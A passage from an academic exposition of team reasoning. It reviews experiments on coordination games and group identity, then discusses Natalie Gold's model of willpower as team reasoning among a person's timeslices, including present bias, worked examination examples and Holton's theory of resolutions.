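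"Explaining Focal Points: Cognitive Hierarchy Theory versus Team Reasoning" (2010) reports two experiments, one that strongly supported team reasoning and another that supported cognitive hierarchy theory. It concludes that the way people reason depends on the context. That is a reasonable reading of the results, but it weakens the predictions of team reasoning theory unless someone can say beforehand which contexts encourage which kind of reasoning.

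Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, tested team reasoning against best replies to random play by varying what players lost if they failed to match. To illustrate with Hi-Lo, suppose a player who chooses high while her partner chooses low loses 3 instead of getting nothing. If she thinks his choices are equally likely, high is worth −0.5 to her and low is worth 0.5, so she should choose low. The best profile for the pair is still (high, high). The results fitted team reasoning better, and team reasoning was the most common pattern of behaviour.

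Colman and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2014, with 68 participants and twelve games, eight with three options and four with four. The options in the first game gave Player 1 these points:

| Player 1's choice | If Player 2 chooses A | If Player 2 chooses B | If Player 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A level-1 player chooses B, which has the highest average payoff. Player 2's best reply to each option is to choose the same one, so a Stackelberg reasoner chooses A, expecting 3 points. A team reasoner who wants the largest total chooses C, because (C, C) gives the pair 7 points, 5 of them to Player 2. Of the 68 players, 28 chose B, 25 chose A and 15 chose C.

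In the smaller games, two theories always predicted the same choice, so the researchers split those choices between the theories using estimates of how common each way of reasoning was. The percentages of choices that matched each theory across all the games were as follows.

| Theory | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 37 | 46 |
| Stackelberg | 31 | 18 |
| Team reasoning | 20 | 27 |
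| Level 2 | 11 | 9 |

A repeat with 59 new participants gave similar results. In the larger games, which had four options, the team-reasoning option attracted 27 per cent and the level-2 option only 9 per cent. Although 27 per cent is close to the 25 per cent expected if everyone chose at random, random choice would have drawn as many people to the level-2 option. If random choices were spread evenly, they could account for at most 9 of the 27 percentage points.

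Two features of the design probably reduced the amount of team reasoning the experiment found. The instructions told players that their objective was to maximise the number of points *they* scored, which comes close to telling them to reason as individuals. The researchers also assumed that a team wants the largest total. In the first game, a pair that cared about equality would prefer (A, A), which gives each player three points, to (C, C), which gives them two and five. Their choice of A would count as Stackelberg reasoning even if they had reasoned as a team.

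The level-1 figures may also need a different interpretation. Players' most common reason in the first experiment was avoiding the worst payoff, and avoiding any option that might pay zero would by itself produce the level-1 choice 47 per cent of the time. Most players, 79 per cent in the first experiment and 88 per cent in the second, reported using more than one reason within a single game. Similarly, Pulford, Colman and Lawrence (2014) found that players in symmetrical three-option games seemed to use Stackelberg reasoning but tended to drop it when it led to small payoffs.

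*Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) examines the conditions that favour team reasoning. Each game had three equilibria, two alike in structure and a third that was always best for the team. The previous section's game with two indistinguishable tens and a single nine is of this kind. A level-1 player chooses one of the tens, since its expected payoff is 10/3 compared with 9/3 for the nine, while a team reasoner chooses the nine.

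Faillo and colleagues found that people were less likely to reason as a team when, as in this example, both players would do better under either of the other equilibria considered on its own. In such cases, a player has to notice that a nine she can reliably reach is worth more than a ten she can't. Team reasoning was more common when the team's best equilibrium also divided the payoffs more equally than the others. Faillo and colleagues suggest that no single theory can explain coordination. Equality also seems to affect both whether people reason as a team and what they want when they do, which bears on the dispute about the group's goal.

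### Changing who counts as "us"

Other experimenters keep the game the same and vary how strongly players feel they belong to a group. If team reasoning depends on identifying with a group, this should change how much they cooperate. It often does, but team reasoning is only one possible explanation. In 1999, De Cremer and Van Vugt reported three experiments suggesting that a stronger group identity makes people value the collective good more, rather than trust one another more. Players who had become more altruistic would behave the same way.

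Guala, Mittone and Ploner, in *Group membership, team preferences, and expectations* (2013), tested the theory more directly by varying what players knew. They assigned participants to groups with little real significance, then had them play a prisoner's dilemma with more than two levels of cooperation. Belonging to the same group consistently increased cooperation only when the shared membership was common knowledge. When one player knew about it and the other didn't, the effects were unsystematic.

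A player who simply likes members of her own group should favour a fellow member whether or not he knows of the connection. The need for common knowledge fits team reasoning better, especially Sugden's version, in which she must have reason to believe that her partner also sees the two of them as a team. It also fits Hindriks's view that people trust one another because they all know they belong to the same group. But people who reason as individuals, and cooperate only when they expect others to, would also respond to common knowledge, because it gives them more reason to expect cooperation.

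One of the three methods that Guala and colleagues used to create groups produced no sense of group identity. People can evidently be assigned to a group without identifying with it, so an experimenter who finds no effect may have tested only the effect of being assigned to a group.

Ciccarone, Di Bartolomeo and Papa, in *The rationale of in-group favoritism. An experimental test of three explanations*, found instead that changes in expectations could not account for the favouritism they observed. They compared a direct preference for one's own group, guilt aversion (the wish not to disappoint others' expectations), and a combination of the two, and attributed the favouritism mainly to the direct preference. If that holds generally, many people who favour their own group are reasoning as individuals who feel more warmly towards its members, so researchers can't use such favouritism as a measure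 of team reasoning.

### Estimating ω

Two of the abstract games from 2008 give a rough estimate of ω, the probability that a player identifies with the group, though the experiments were not designed to measure it. In Games 2 and 5 an individual reasoner chooses E. If one player chooses C and the other E, they average £7, the same as if both chose E. A lone C therefore does not harm the group, so in Bacharach's theory everyone who identifies with the group should choose C, however small ω is. If nobody chose C for any other reason, ω was 0.57 in Game 2 and 0.54 in Game 5. If some players chose C out of altruism, these estimates are too high.

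Because a lone C is harmless in those games, neither can test the prediction that team reasoners stop cooperating when ω falls below a threshold. Game 1 can, at least in principle, because a player who chooses C while her partner chooses E leaves the pair with an average of only £5. Suppose that those who don't identify divide between D and E in the same proportions as the people who didn't choose C, about two to one. A lone C then yields an average of about £6.37, compared with £7 if that player chooses D. Mutual C yields £8 and mutual D yields £7. The protocol in which both choose C is therefore better than the one in which both choose D when

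ω² × (8 − 7) ≥ 2ω(1 − ω) × (7 − 6.37),

which makes the threshold about 0.56. The actual share choosing C was 0.53, too close to the threshold to count for or against the theory.

To apply either Bacharach's threshold or Sugden's requirement of assurance, a researcher needs to know how confident each player was about her partner's choice. The players' stated expectations don't help much with this, because each player only named the option she thought her partner would choose. Someone who thought C 55 per cent likely would have given the same answer as someone who was certain of it.

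In *A choice for "me" or for "us"?* (2012), David Butler extended Bacharach's theory to derive a critical ratio of the cost of cooperating to its benefit. He used it to predict how cooperation would vary between games, and reported two experiments that supported his predictions. Colman and colleagues count his results as evidence for team reasoning, but altruists also cooperate more when cooperating costs less. A sudden collapse of cooperation at the critical ratio would distinguish Bacharach's theory from altruism. However, if players had different impressions of ω, each would stop cooperating at a different ratio, and the sudden collapse could disappear. An experimenter could reduce this problem by telling everyone how many earlier participants had cooperated.

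The evidence for team reasoning so far comes from two kinds of game, each of which leaves open an explanation that the other rules out. In dilemmas such as Game 5, players' concern for their own earnings can't explain why they cooperate, but concern for a partner they expect to cooperate can. In pure coordination games, concern for the partner makes no difference, but level-k reasoning often leads to the same choice as team reasoning. Unlike either alternative, team reasoning can explain behaviour in both kinds of game, and Bardsley and Ule's results suggest that what looks like team reasoning isn't always a best reply to a partner expected to choose at random. The experiments give much less support to the idea that everyone reasons as a team member, or that the same person does so from one game to the next.

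## One person as a team of successive timeslices

Economists often describe a single person as a series of decision-makers who each control the choices made at one moment and whose interests can conflict. Gold argues that these decision-makers can reason as a team, just as different people can, and that doing so is what we call willpower.

### The timeslice model

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". In practice, models that treat a person this way include only the few moments when she has a decision to make. The timeslice at each moment does what she prefers, given what she expects later timeslices to do.

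Using the model doesn't require believing that people really are made of temporal parts. Gold defends it on the grounds that people make choices and have experiences at particular times, and view other times from a distance. For example, when people imagine scenes far from the present, they tend to picture themselves from outside rather than through their own eyes.

The model leaves out the intention to perform the whole action. Suppose a woman crosses a two-lane street, first walking to the middle and then to the far side. In the model, her first timeslice walks to the middle because she predicts that the second will want to go on, and the second goes on because she would rather be on the far side. The woman gets across without any timeslice intending to cross the street.

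A decision theorist could reply that nobody would model such a simple case with separate timeslices, because the timeslices' interests coincide. Gold answers that the model still can't explain why a person's timeslices sometimes agree and sometimes don't, or how she might bring them into agreement without changing her circumstances.

### Present bias at the cinema

Timeslices often disagree because of present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to what is happening now. In *Doing It Now or Later*, the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February almost everybody would choose the seven hours, but when 1 April arrives, most people put the work off until the 15th.

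If u₁, u₂ and so on are a person's experiences in each period, her timeslice in period t maximises

uₜ + β(uₜ₊₁ + uₜ₊₂ + …),

where β is less than 1 if she has a present bias. (The full version also discounts later periods at a steady rate, which the example below leaves out.) When β is one half, her present experience counts double.

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's main example, a person goes to the cinema every Saturday. Over the next four weeks it will show a mediocre film worth 3 to her, a good one worth 5, a great one worth 8 and a Johnny Depp film worth 13. She has to spend one of those evenings writing a report instead. The table shows how much each timeslice thinks she loses by writing it in a given week. It follows Gold's version, in which timeslices care about past weeks as well as future ones.

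| Report written in | Timeslice 1 | Timeslice 2 | Timeslice 3 | Timeslice 4 | Each film counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Week 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Week 3 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Week 4 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 26 | 13 |

Someone without present bias writes the report in week 1 and misses the mediocre film. A biased person's choice depends on whether she foresees her bias.

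A naive person doesn't foresee this. In week 1 she would rather lose 5 next week than 6 now, so she goes to the cinema, sure that she will write the report next Saturday. In week 2 she would rather lose 8 later than 10 now, and in week 3 she would rather lose 13 than 16. So she writes the report in week 4 and misses the best film.

A sophisticated person knows that she will be biased later too, and reasons backwards from the end. In week 3 she would put the report off and miss the Depp film. In week 2 she would be choosing between losing 10 at once and losing 13 in week 4, so she would write the report then. Because she knows she will write it in week 2, she can safely see the mediocre film in week 1, and she procrastinates for one week instead of three.

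Foresight can also make matters worse. Suppose she instead has a coupon for just one of the four films. A person without present bias waits for the Depp film, and a naive person waits until week 3 and then gives in to the great one. A sophisticated person foresees giving in that week, which makes waiting less attractive in week 2 and therefore in week 1, so she uses the coupon on the mediocre film.

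Most people seem partly naive and partly sophisticated. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that some pay to restrict their future choices, for instance by entering an alcohol clinic, which would be pointless if they expected to behave well anyway. Others keep predicting that they will find the will to stop smoking tomorrow.

Before the first Saturday, our cinema-goer could tear up her ticket or bet a colleague that she will finish the report that week. But in the standard model she can't simply decide to write it and rely on that decision. In Gold's proposal, by contrast, a timeslice who identifies with the person over time asks what that person should do, looks at the last column of the table, and writes the report in week 1.

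But this example doesn't show that she needs to reason as a team. Once the first timeslice has written the report, the later ones have nothing left to do. Even without team reasoning, a timeslice who cared equally about all four weeks would have written it too.

### Jo's examination

Gold and Sugden devised an example in which the benefit depends on more than one timeslice. Jo has an exam on day 3 and can study or rest on each of the two days before it. A day of study is unpleasant and counts as −3, while a day of rest counts as 0. Her experience on day 3 is worth 10 if she studied on both days, 5 if on only one, and 0 if on neither.

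Jo's three timeslices are Jo1, Jo2 and Jo3. Suppose each cares about all three days but counts her own experience double. If Jo studies on both days, her experiences are −3, −3 and 10, which add up to 4. Jo1 counts her own −3 a second time, so the plan is worth 1 to her. The other payoffs follow in the same way and are listed in the order Jo1, Jo2, Jo3.

| | Jo2: study | Jo2: rest |
|---|---|---|
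| Jo1: study | 1, 1, 14 | −1, 2, 7 |
| Jo1: rest | 2, −1, 7 | 0, 0, 0 |

Jo1 and Jo2 are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by resting, whatever the other does, but both prefer two days of study to two days of rest. A day of study makes Jo3's experience better by 5 and the studying timeslice's worse by 3, so a timeslice will rest if she gives her own experience more than 5/3 times the weight she gives to the others'.

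Jo's timeslices move in turn, unlike the players in the fishing game. In *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, Gold compares their situation to David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each could help the other with the harvest, but the one who received help first would have no reason to return it. Both foresee this, so neither helps and both lose their crops. Jo1 can likewise foresee that Jo2 will rest, so she rests too.

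Sugden's mutually assured team reasoning could get Jo to study. Jo1 and Jo2 can each guarantee themselves 0 by resting, and the study plan gives each 1, so both benefit from the plan. If Jo1 has reason to believe that Jo2 will do her part, Jo1 can do her own. This fits the common experience that it is hard to start a diet or a course of study without some confidence of keeping it up.

But Gold doubts that a theory built on reciprocity suits a single person. She also points out that a team goal combining both timeslices' preferences risks counting some experiences twice. Jo1's preferences already include concern for Jo2's experiences, so the goal would count those experiences once through Jo2's preferences and again through Jo1's.

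Bacharach's version avoids this if the team payoff is just the sum of the three experiences. That sum is 4 for two days of study, 2 for one and 0 for none, so each day of study adds 2 whatever Jo does on the other day. A timeslice who identifies with the person over time should study even if she is certain the other will rest, as in Pacuit and Roy's game about hard work.

Gold sees two problems with this result. People don't usually begin a demanding plan if they expect to abandon it, yet here Jo1 should study regardless. Jo1 also has no need to think about a team, because a timeslice who just added up everyone's experiences would reach the same conclusion.

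### When the examination is pass-fail

Gold therefore changes the example so that Jo passes only if she studies on both days. Passing is worth 10 and failing is worth 0. The three experiences now add up as follows.

| | Jo2: study | Jo2: rest |
|---|---|---|
| Jo1: study | 4 | −3 |
| Jo1: rest | −3 | 0 |

A single day of study is now wasted. If Jo1 rests, Jo2 should rest as well, whether or not she identifies with the person over time. If Jo1 studies, she is relying on Jo2. Let ω be the probability that Jo2 identifies, and suppose that she rests if she doesn't. Jo1 should study if

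4ω − 3(1 − ω) > 0,

which means that ω must be above 3/7, or about 0.43.

In the fishing game, the threshold depended on whether a team reasoner counted the cases in which she herself fails to identify. Here, counting them makes no difference as long as Jo2 remembers what Jo1 did. If Jo1 doesn't identify, she rests, Jo2 sees no point in studying, and the team gets 0, just as it would without a plan. If Jo2 couldn't remember, she might study for nothing, and the *ex ante* threshold would rise to 0.6.

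Gold doesn't extend the example to longer plans, but the calculation is straightforward. Suppose Jo needs three days of study to pass. Each day of study lowers her payoff by 3, and a pass is worth 15. Each later timeslice has an independent probability ω of identifying with the team, and rests if she doesn't identify. The table shows the team's expected gain if a timeslice studies instead of giving up, assuming all earlier ones have studied.

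| Timeslice | Expected gain from studying | Worth studying if |
|---|---|---|
| Jo1 | 15ω² − 3 − 3ω − 3ω² = 12ω² − 3ω − 3 | ω is above about 0.64 |
| Jo2 | 15ω − 3 − 3ω = 12ω − 3 | ω is above 1/4 |
| Jo3 | 15 − 3 = 12 | always |

In Jo1's row, 15ω² is the value of a pass, 15, multiplied by ω², the chance that both later timeslices identify. Jo1 is certain to incur her own loss of 3. Jo2 incurs hers only if she identifies, and Jo3 incurs hers only if both she and Jo2 identify.

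The plan becomes easier to justify as it goes on, because effort already spent no longer counts and fewer timeslices remain that could fail to do their part. At ω = 0.5, Jo1 should not start, but if she does, Jo2 should carry on.

Longer plans are harder to start. If a pass is worth 5 for every day of study required, the first timeslice needs ω to be about 0.74 in a four-day plan and about 0.97 in a thirty-day plan. That seems too pessimistic, since people do finish long courses of study. One likely reason is that one person's timeslices aren't independent. Someone who identifies with her longer-term self today is probably more likely to do so tomorrow, which makes it more reasonable to begin.

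### Does Jo need a team?

Gold's calculation of the 3/7 threshold assumes that Jo2 rests if she doesn't identify, which is right if she cares only about her own day. But suppose she cares about all three days and counts her own double, as she did before. Once Jo1 has studied, another day of study loses 6 and gains 10 by Jo2's own weighting, so she studies. Jo1 can foresee this, and the whole plan is worth 1 to her, so she studies too. The self-control problem disappears without team reasoning. It returns only if Jo2 gives her own experience more than 10/3 times the weight of the others', a much stronger bias than the one at the cinema.

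A pass mark therefore partly counteracts present bias. When the examination rewarded each day separately, a day of study brought only 5. With a pass mark, the last day brings 10, enough to persuade a moderately biased timeslice to study. People who set themselves all-or-nothing targets may be taking advantage of this effect.

Jo1 and Jo2 may need to identify with the person over time, or they may only need to care equally about all of her experiences. In *Guard against temptation*, Gold (2021) argues that equal concern may not be enough when a benefit has a threshold, because the timeslices then have to coordinate. The first section made a similar point about two impartial altruists, who could both defect because each expected the other to.

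However, those altruists chose at the same time, whereas Jo2 chooses after Jo1. If Jo1 has studied, a Jo2 who cares equally about all three days will study too, because studying gives 4 and resting gives −3. If Jo1 has rested, this Jo2 will rest, because studying gives −3 and resting gives 0. Jo1 can work this out, so she should study when ω, the chance that Jo2 has this equal concern, is above 3/7. So in Gold's example, timeslices who reason one at a time with equal concern behave exactly like a team.

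Team reasoning would make a difference if later timeslices couldn't check what earlier ones had done. A man trying to cut down on snacks may have only a vague idea of how many he ate last week. If his timeslices care equally about his whole life but each suspects that the others have been giving in, they may all give in, although none would want to if the rest were resisting. Timeslices that compare whole plans can avoid this if they think the others are likely enough to be doing the same.

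### Do real temptations have thresholds?

Most benefits of resisting temptation build up gradually. Each cigarette harms a smoker very slightly, and each dessert adds a little to a dieter's weight. Gold accepts this, but argues that people usually want a difference they can notice. The smoker wants to feel healthier, and the dieter wants to lose a kilo or fit into a particular dress. Refusing one dessert makes no noticeable difference, so it seems worthwhile only if enough later timeslices will refuse theirs.

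This is a plausible account of how temptation looks to the person who feels it. Whether it correctly describes what is at stake depends on what she values. If she cares about fitting into the dress, just missing her target leaves her with nothing. If she cares about her health, a few weeks of dieting have done her some good even if she then gives up, and the original examination example, where each day of study had its own reward, is the better model. She would then be wrong to think that there is no point in resisting now because she will only give in tomorrow, and that thought would give her an excuse to give in today.

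Real targets also tend to leave some slack. Someone who aims to go to the gym twenty times in a month can miss the first few days and still succeed, so her early timeslices can leave the work to later ones, as the cinema-goer did. In Gold's account, the best plan for the person may include some lapses. She contrasts this with theories, such as the psychologist George Ainslie's, in which a person's long-range interest requires the same action in every period.

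A present choice can also depend on later ones without any threshold. In Gold's example of a stopping problem, a woman at teatime would most like to eat one biscuit, would rather have none than two, and knows that after the first she will want a second. A sophisticated timeslice eats none, although every timeslice would have preferred one biscuit to none. Suppose that, for the person over time, one biscuit is worth 1, none is worth 0 and two are worth −2. The first timeslice should eat a biscuit only if she thinks the next is more than two-thirds likely to stop. This may be a better model of everyday self-control than the pass-fail examination, because it doesn't require a target but still depends on how far a person can trust herself later.

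### How a timeslice comes to identify

People in experiments may need a prompt before they see a stranger as part of a team, but a person already knows that she will still exist tomorrow. Gold suggests that people may think of themselves as lasting over time by default. On this view, the question is why they sometimes stop. Her answer is that temptation draws attention to the conflict between what a person wants now and what would be best for her in the long run. This may weaken identification with the longer-term self, much as Bacharach thought the fear of a double-cross could weaken identification with a group.

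Gold calls a timeslice's identification with the person over time "self identifying", and takes two possible mechanisms for it from the psychologist William James. James thought that the present self feels continuous with nearby selves because it resembles them. If so, identification should weaken when a person looks further ahead or expects to change a lot.

James also thought that people recognise past and future selves as their own in a way that doesn't depend on resemblance. He compared this to an owner picking out his cattle by their brand, which they carry because they already belong to him. Similarly, a woman of thirty may expect to have little in common with herself at eighty and still regard the old woman's pension as her own concern. James's claim is about how people think of themselves, whereas the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that people have reason to think this way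 because each has one life to lead.

The two mechanisms suggest different remedies for a weak will. Dwelling on what will stay the same should help if resemblance matters most, while recalling the long-term goals that all the timeslices share should help if ownership does. Remembering an earlier intention might work in the second way.

Gold cites borderline personality disorder as evidence that identification affects self-control. People with this condition often have an unstable sense of who they are and can be extremely impulsive, and she argues that her account explains why these traits occur together. But both traits are among the criteria for diagnosing the disorder, so some of the association may come from how psychiatrists select patients. The association also can't show which trait causes the other.

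### Experiments on connectedness

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a person may reasonably care less about a future self with whom she has weaker psychological connections, such as shared memories, beliefs and aims. Psychologists have tested whether people do care less, mainly by measuring patience, or how willing people are to wait for a larger reward.

In a study Daniel Bartels and Lance Rips published in 2010, 39 students rated from 0 to 100 how connected they felt to their future selves one to forty years ahead. They also said how much money at a later date would be as good as a given sum at an earlier one. Students tended to be less patient over periods in which they expected to change more, and the median of their individual correlations was −0.65. But students who felt more connected to their future selves than others did were not reliably more patient over the same delay.

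People might expect the most change in the near future and also be most impatient then, but for unrelated reasons, so Bartels and Rips also used fictional characters. Each character would go through one event that changes a person deeply, such as a religious conversion, in 10, 20 or 30 years. Participants chose between payments on the character's behalf, and the researchers scored their patience from 1 to 4. Participants were less patient over periods that contained the major event (2.86 on average) than over periods that didn't (3.18). In a second version, the events were ones that should not affect the character's need for money or chance of receiving it, and the gap shrank to 2.96 against 3.11. People also moved extra days of holiday to before a major event, but they did not reliably postpone extra days of work until after it.

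Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, tried to change how connected people felt to their future selves. They approached 141 university students one or two weeks before graduation. Some read that graduation tends to change a person's core identity, and the rest read that identity stays much the same. All then chose between a gift certificate in a week and a larger one in a year, and had a chance of winning one of their choices. Students who had read that identity changes wanted an average of $67 extra to wait, compared with $51 for the others.

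The first group may have been less patient only because they felt less sure what they would want in a year. In a second study, with 118 young adults, Bartels and Urminsky let half of them postpone their choice of shop until the certificate became usable. This option made people more patient in general, but a weaker sense of connection reduced patience just as much as before.

In their third study, 97 students read the same passage, which said that experts disagree about how stable identity is. The researchers then asked them how easily they could think of either two or ten reasons why their own identity would remain stable over the next year. Those asked about ten expected more difficulty and then felt less connected to their future selves. They were also less patient, choosing to buy a laptop 1.8 months earlier on average when its price would fall from $2,000 to $1,000 over the year.

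Another study measured how connected students felt to their future selves and, three weeks later, asked them to choose between gift cards. Among the 57 who took part both times, the correlation between connectedness and patience was 0.29.

Bartels and Urminsky replicated the graduation result in a further study. In later experiments, they found that feeling connected to the future self reduced people's spending only when they were thinking about other uses for the money. These results support the effect, but less strongly than replications by other researchers would.

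Even if the effect is secure, it may not concern the kind of impatience that creates the problems in this section. The cinema-goer and Jo in the original examination both go wrong because of present bias. A person who discounts the future steadily may save very little, but she won't keep making plans and then abandoning them. In a study of 71 adults, Bartels and Urminsky measured the two kinds of impatience separately. After allowing for present bias, a reward a year away kept 82 per cent of its value for people who felt more connected to their future selves and 70 per cent for those who felt less connected. They found no significant effect on patience over one month, or on the difference between people's short-term and long-term discounting. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect, but it gives no evidence that feeling connected to one's future self reduces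 present bias.

The experiments also don't show that anyone reasons as a team. Gold acknowledges that seeing a future self as connected to oneself is not the same as seeing the two as one agent, and that a stronger connection might just make people more altruistic towards their future selves. The tasks also give the future self nothing to do. A student who chooses the later gift certificate only has to wait for it, so she has no plan to share with her later timeslices and no reason to wonder whether they will do their part.

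A better test would use a task that lasts several days and pays only if the participant works on it every day. Experimenters could vary how likely participants think they are to keep going and how connected they feel to their future selves. To separate team reasoning from equal concern, experimenters would also need a version in which participants couldn't tell on later days whether their earlier work had counted.

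## Intentions as plans handed to later timeslices

When Jo decides to study on both days before her exam, she forms an intention about what a later timeslice of herself will do. In the standard model, that intention alone does not affect what the later timeslice does.

Gold explores this problem through the woman at teatime who wants just one biscuit but, once she has eaten it, would rather have a second. She has learned nothing new, and she knew beforehand that her judgement would change and then change back. She could have given away the rest of the packet, but suppose that she relied only on her intention to stop. Gold finds three puzzles here:

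1. If the woman asks herself after one biscuit whether to have another, what makes it rational to refuse?
2. She resolved to refuse because she expected her judgement to change, so she can infer that she probably now disagrees with the resolution. What motivates her to keep it?
3. How could she rationally form the intention in the first place, if she expected to have good reason to drop it?

### Holton's account of resolutions

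The philosopher Richard Holton thinks a resolution works by keeping a person from reconsidering what to do. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), he defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to defeat desires the person expects to have later. Someone is weak-willed if they unreasonably revise a resolution because of those desires. A man who keeps vowing to give up meat and keeps giving in is therefore weak-willed, while a man who believes he should give it up but has never tried to is inconsistent but not weak-willed.

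In Holton's view, people keep their resolutions mainly by refusing to reconsider them, which takes effort. They may still remind themselves of a resolution, as long as they don't suspend it while they weigh the options again. He finds support in Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have one biscuit at once or two if they waited. The children who waited mostly distracted themselves by covering their eyes, singing or making faces, and one took a nap. Some also quietly repeated what they were waiting for.

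Holton argues that refusing to reconsider a resolution can be rational. He imagines a young, healthy smoker who has good reason to give up soon, though no particular cigarette will do her much harm. It seems unreasonable for her to smoke this morning if she has resolved to stop today, but perfectly reasonable if she has resolved to stop next week. The resolution appears to have given her a reason to refuse the cigarette, yet people can't give themselves a reason to do something just by deciding to do it. Holton replies that the resolution gives her a reason not to reopen the question, which is different from a reason to refuse the cigarette once she has reopened it. He defends the habit of not reconsidering because people who have it are better at achieving their long-term goals. But someone who resolves out of curiosity to go without water for two days, and becomes desperately thirsty after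 one, would be merely stubborn to persist.

Gold calls theories of this kind "rational non-reconsideration" accounts. The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that a tempted person may find it very hard not to reconsider, and that once she does, these accounts no longer help her. Holton accepts that it would then be rational for her to change her mind, and John Broome, who holds a similar view, thinks that reopening the question cancels the intention. On these accounts, the woman who immediately refuses a second biscuit keeps to her intention, but if she stops to think about it, she should eat the biscuit.

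This result depends on the assumption that a rational person acts on her ranking of the options at the time of action. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, asks why she should always follow that ranking. His solution, in *Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint* (2014), appeals to the regret she expects to feel later and to her concern with governing her own life over time.

Holton has a better answer to the puzzle about motivation. According to the summary of his 2004 paper *Rational Resolve* in Holton's *Bibliography*, a resolute person doesn't reconsider what to do or what would be best. Her judgement therefore hasn't changed, although it would if she reconsidered. Gold doubts that she could avoid inferring that it has changed. But a person can know that she would reach a different conclusion at teatime without accepting it, especially if she thinks teatime is a bad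 time to judge. Bratman's objection is more damaging because it applies to anyone who does reconsider.

In his 2009 book, Holton added that a resolution includes a second intention not to be deflected from the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) argues that temptation can overcome the second intention as easily as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises the same doubt about theories that replace the second intention with a desire. In *A Higher-Order Approach to Diachronic Continence*, Rioux instead draws on higher-order evidence, or evidence about how far a person can trust her own reasoning.

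### The first timeslice as director

On Gold's account, the woman can reconsider whether to have a second biscuit. If the timeslice holding the empty plate identifies with the person over time, it asks what would be best for that person, concludes that she should stop at one, and refuses the second, though it may still notice that it would enjoy another. The timeslice's own judgement has changed, but the judgement about what is best for the person has not. In the same way, a member of a group can know that the group's plan is not the best one for her and still carry it out.

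This explains how refusing can be rational, but it seems to require every timeslice to work out the best plan for a whole life. Gold avoids this with Bacharach's idea of a team mechanism. Someone has to compute the best combination of actions, identify each member's part and tell her what it is, and then the members have to act. In ordinary team reasoning, every member does all of this for herself. In what Bacharach called simple direction, one member computes the plan and instructs the others, who only follow their instructions.

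A football coach directs a team in this way. The role can also rotate, as the headship of a university department does. Members needn't know the whole plan. A resistance cell, for example, may tell each person only her own part for safety. But members need some reason to trust the director's judgement.

In Gold's account, the first timeslice is the director. It works out the best plan for the person and stores it in memory as an intention. A later timeslice that identifies with the person can recall its part and carry it out without repeating the reasoning. This is useful for people with limited time to think, whereas the agents of standard theory can recalculate everything instantly.

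Some philosophers have described self-control as a bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, objects that the earlier self will no longer be there to respond if the later one breaks the bargain. Direction avoids this difficulty because the director needs nothing in return, so a coach, for example, could give the team its instructions and leave.

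A director can also choose between equally good plans, which team reasoning alone can't do. For Holton's smoker, stopping today and stopping tomorrow may be about equally good for the person over time. The first timeslice can pick a day. But if the timeslice on that day identifies with the person and recalculates, it will find that stopping tomorrow is still about as good, and the next day's timeslice may find the same. To stop at all, she has to follow the plan without recalculating. In such cases Gold's theory seems to need some of the reluctance to reconsider that Holton describes.

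### Instructions and reminders

According to Gold, an intention provides instructions for any later timeslice that identifies with the person, and remembering the intention may make a timeslice more likely to do so.

The first job answers the puzzle of how someone can form an intention she expects to have reason to drop. A later timeslice will have reason to drop the plan if it reasons only for itself, but the planner doesn't know that it will reason this way. She can plan for the case in which it identifies with the person, while allowing for the chance that it won't.

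A plan's instructions are no use to a timeslice that doesn't identify with the person over time, so an intention also needs to prompt that identification. Gold suggests that recalling a plan brings to mind the person who made it and the interests that all the person's timeslices share. Gold cites researchers who argue that people find it hard to remember an experience without also feeling that they are the person who had it.

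Even a small effect could make a plan worthwhile. In the pass-fail version of Jo's examination, Jo1 should study only if the chance that Jo2 identifies is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Suppose that remembering a plan would raise this chance from 0.40 to 0.50.

| Chance that Jo2 identifies | Expected team payoff if Jo1 studies | Team payoff if Jo1 rests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (no plan to remember) | 0.40 × 4 − 0.60 × 3 = −0.2 | 0 |
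| 0.50 (Jo2 remembers the plan) | 0.50 × 4 − 0.50 × 3 = 0.5 | 0 |

The plan changes what Jo1 should do from resting to studying. In standard theory, a plan can only be a correct prediction of what later timeslices would have done anyway, but here the chance is 0.50 only because Jo made the plan.

The same reasoning could be wishful. If remembering the plan leaves the chance at 0.40, a Jo1 who counts on 0.50 will begin a course of study that loses 0.2 on average. She makes much the same mistake as the naive cinema-goer, who trusted her future self to write the report. Remembering the plan may also raise the chance, but not by enough. The woman at teatime should start eating only if her chance of stopping is above two thirds, so if a resolution raises it from 0.40 to only 0.50, she should still eat none.

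Some of the evidence Holton cites suggests that reminders can backfire. Mischel found that children who could see the reward for waiting did far worse than those who couldn't, though he had expected them to wait longer. In other research, thinking about the benefits of holding out made people more likely to give in, unless those benefits were much larger than the benefits of giving in. Gold's prompt is supposed to work partly by drawing attention to long-term interests, which sounds rather similar. These studies didn't measure identification, so they don't refute her. To test her proposal, experimenters would need to compare reminding people that *they* had made a plan with reminding them of what the plan would bring.

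Gold describes the power of resolutions as "parasitic" on team reasoning, because a resolution helps only if it leads a timeslice to identify with the person. An advantage over Holton's account is that a woman who starts to reconsider may still reason as the person over time and refuse the biscuit. Gold also doesn't need any part of a resolution to be immune to temptation, only for the resolution to improve the odds. But her theory offers less assurance, because the plan won't influence a timeslice if temptation stops it from identifying with the person.

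### Forgotten, faulty and outdated plans

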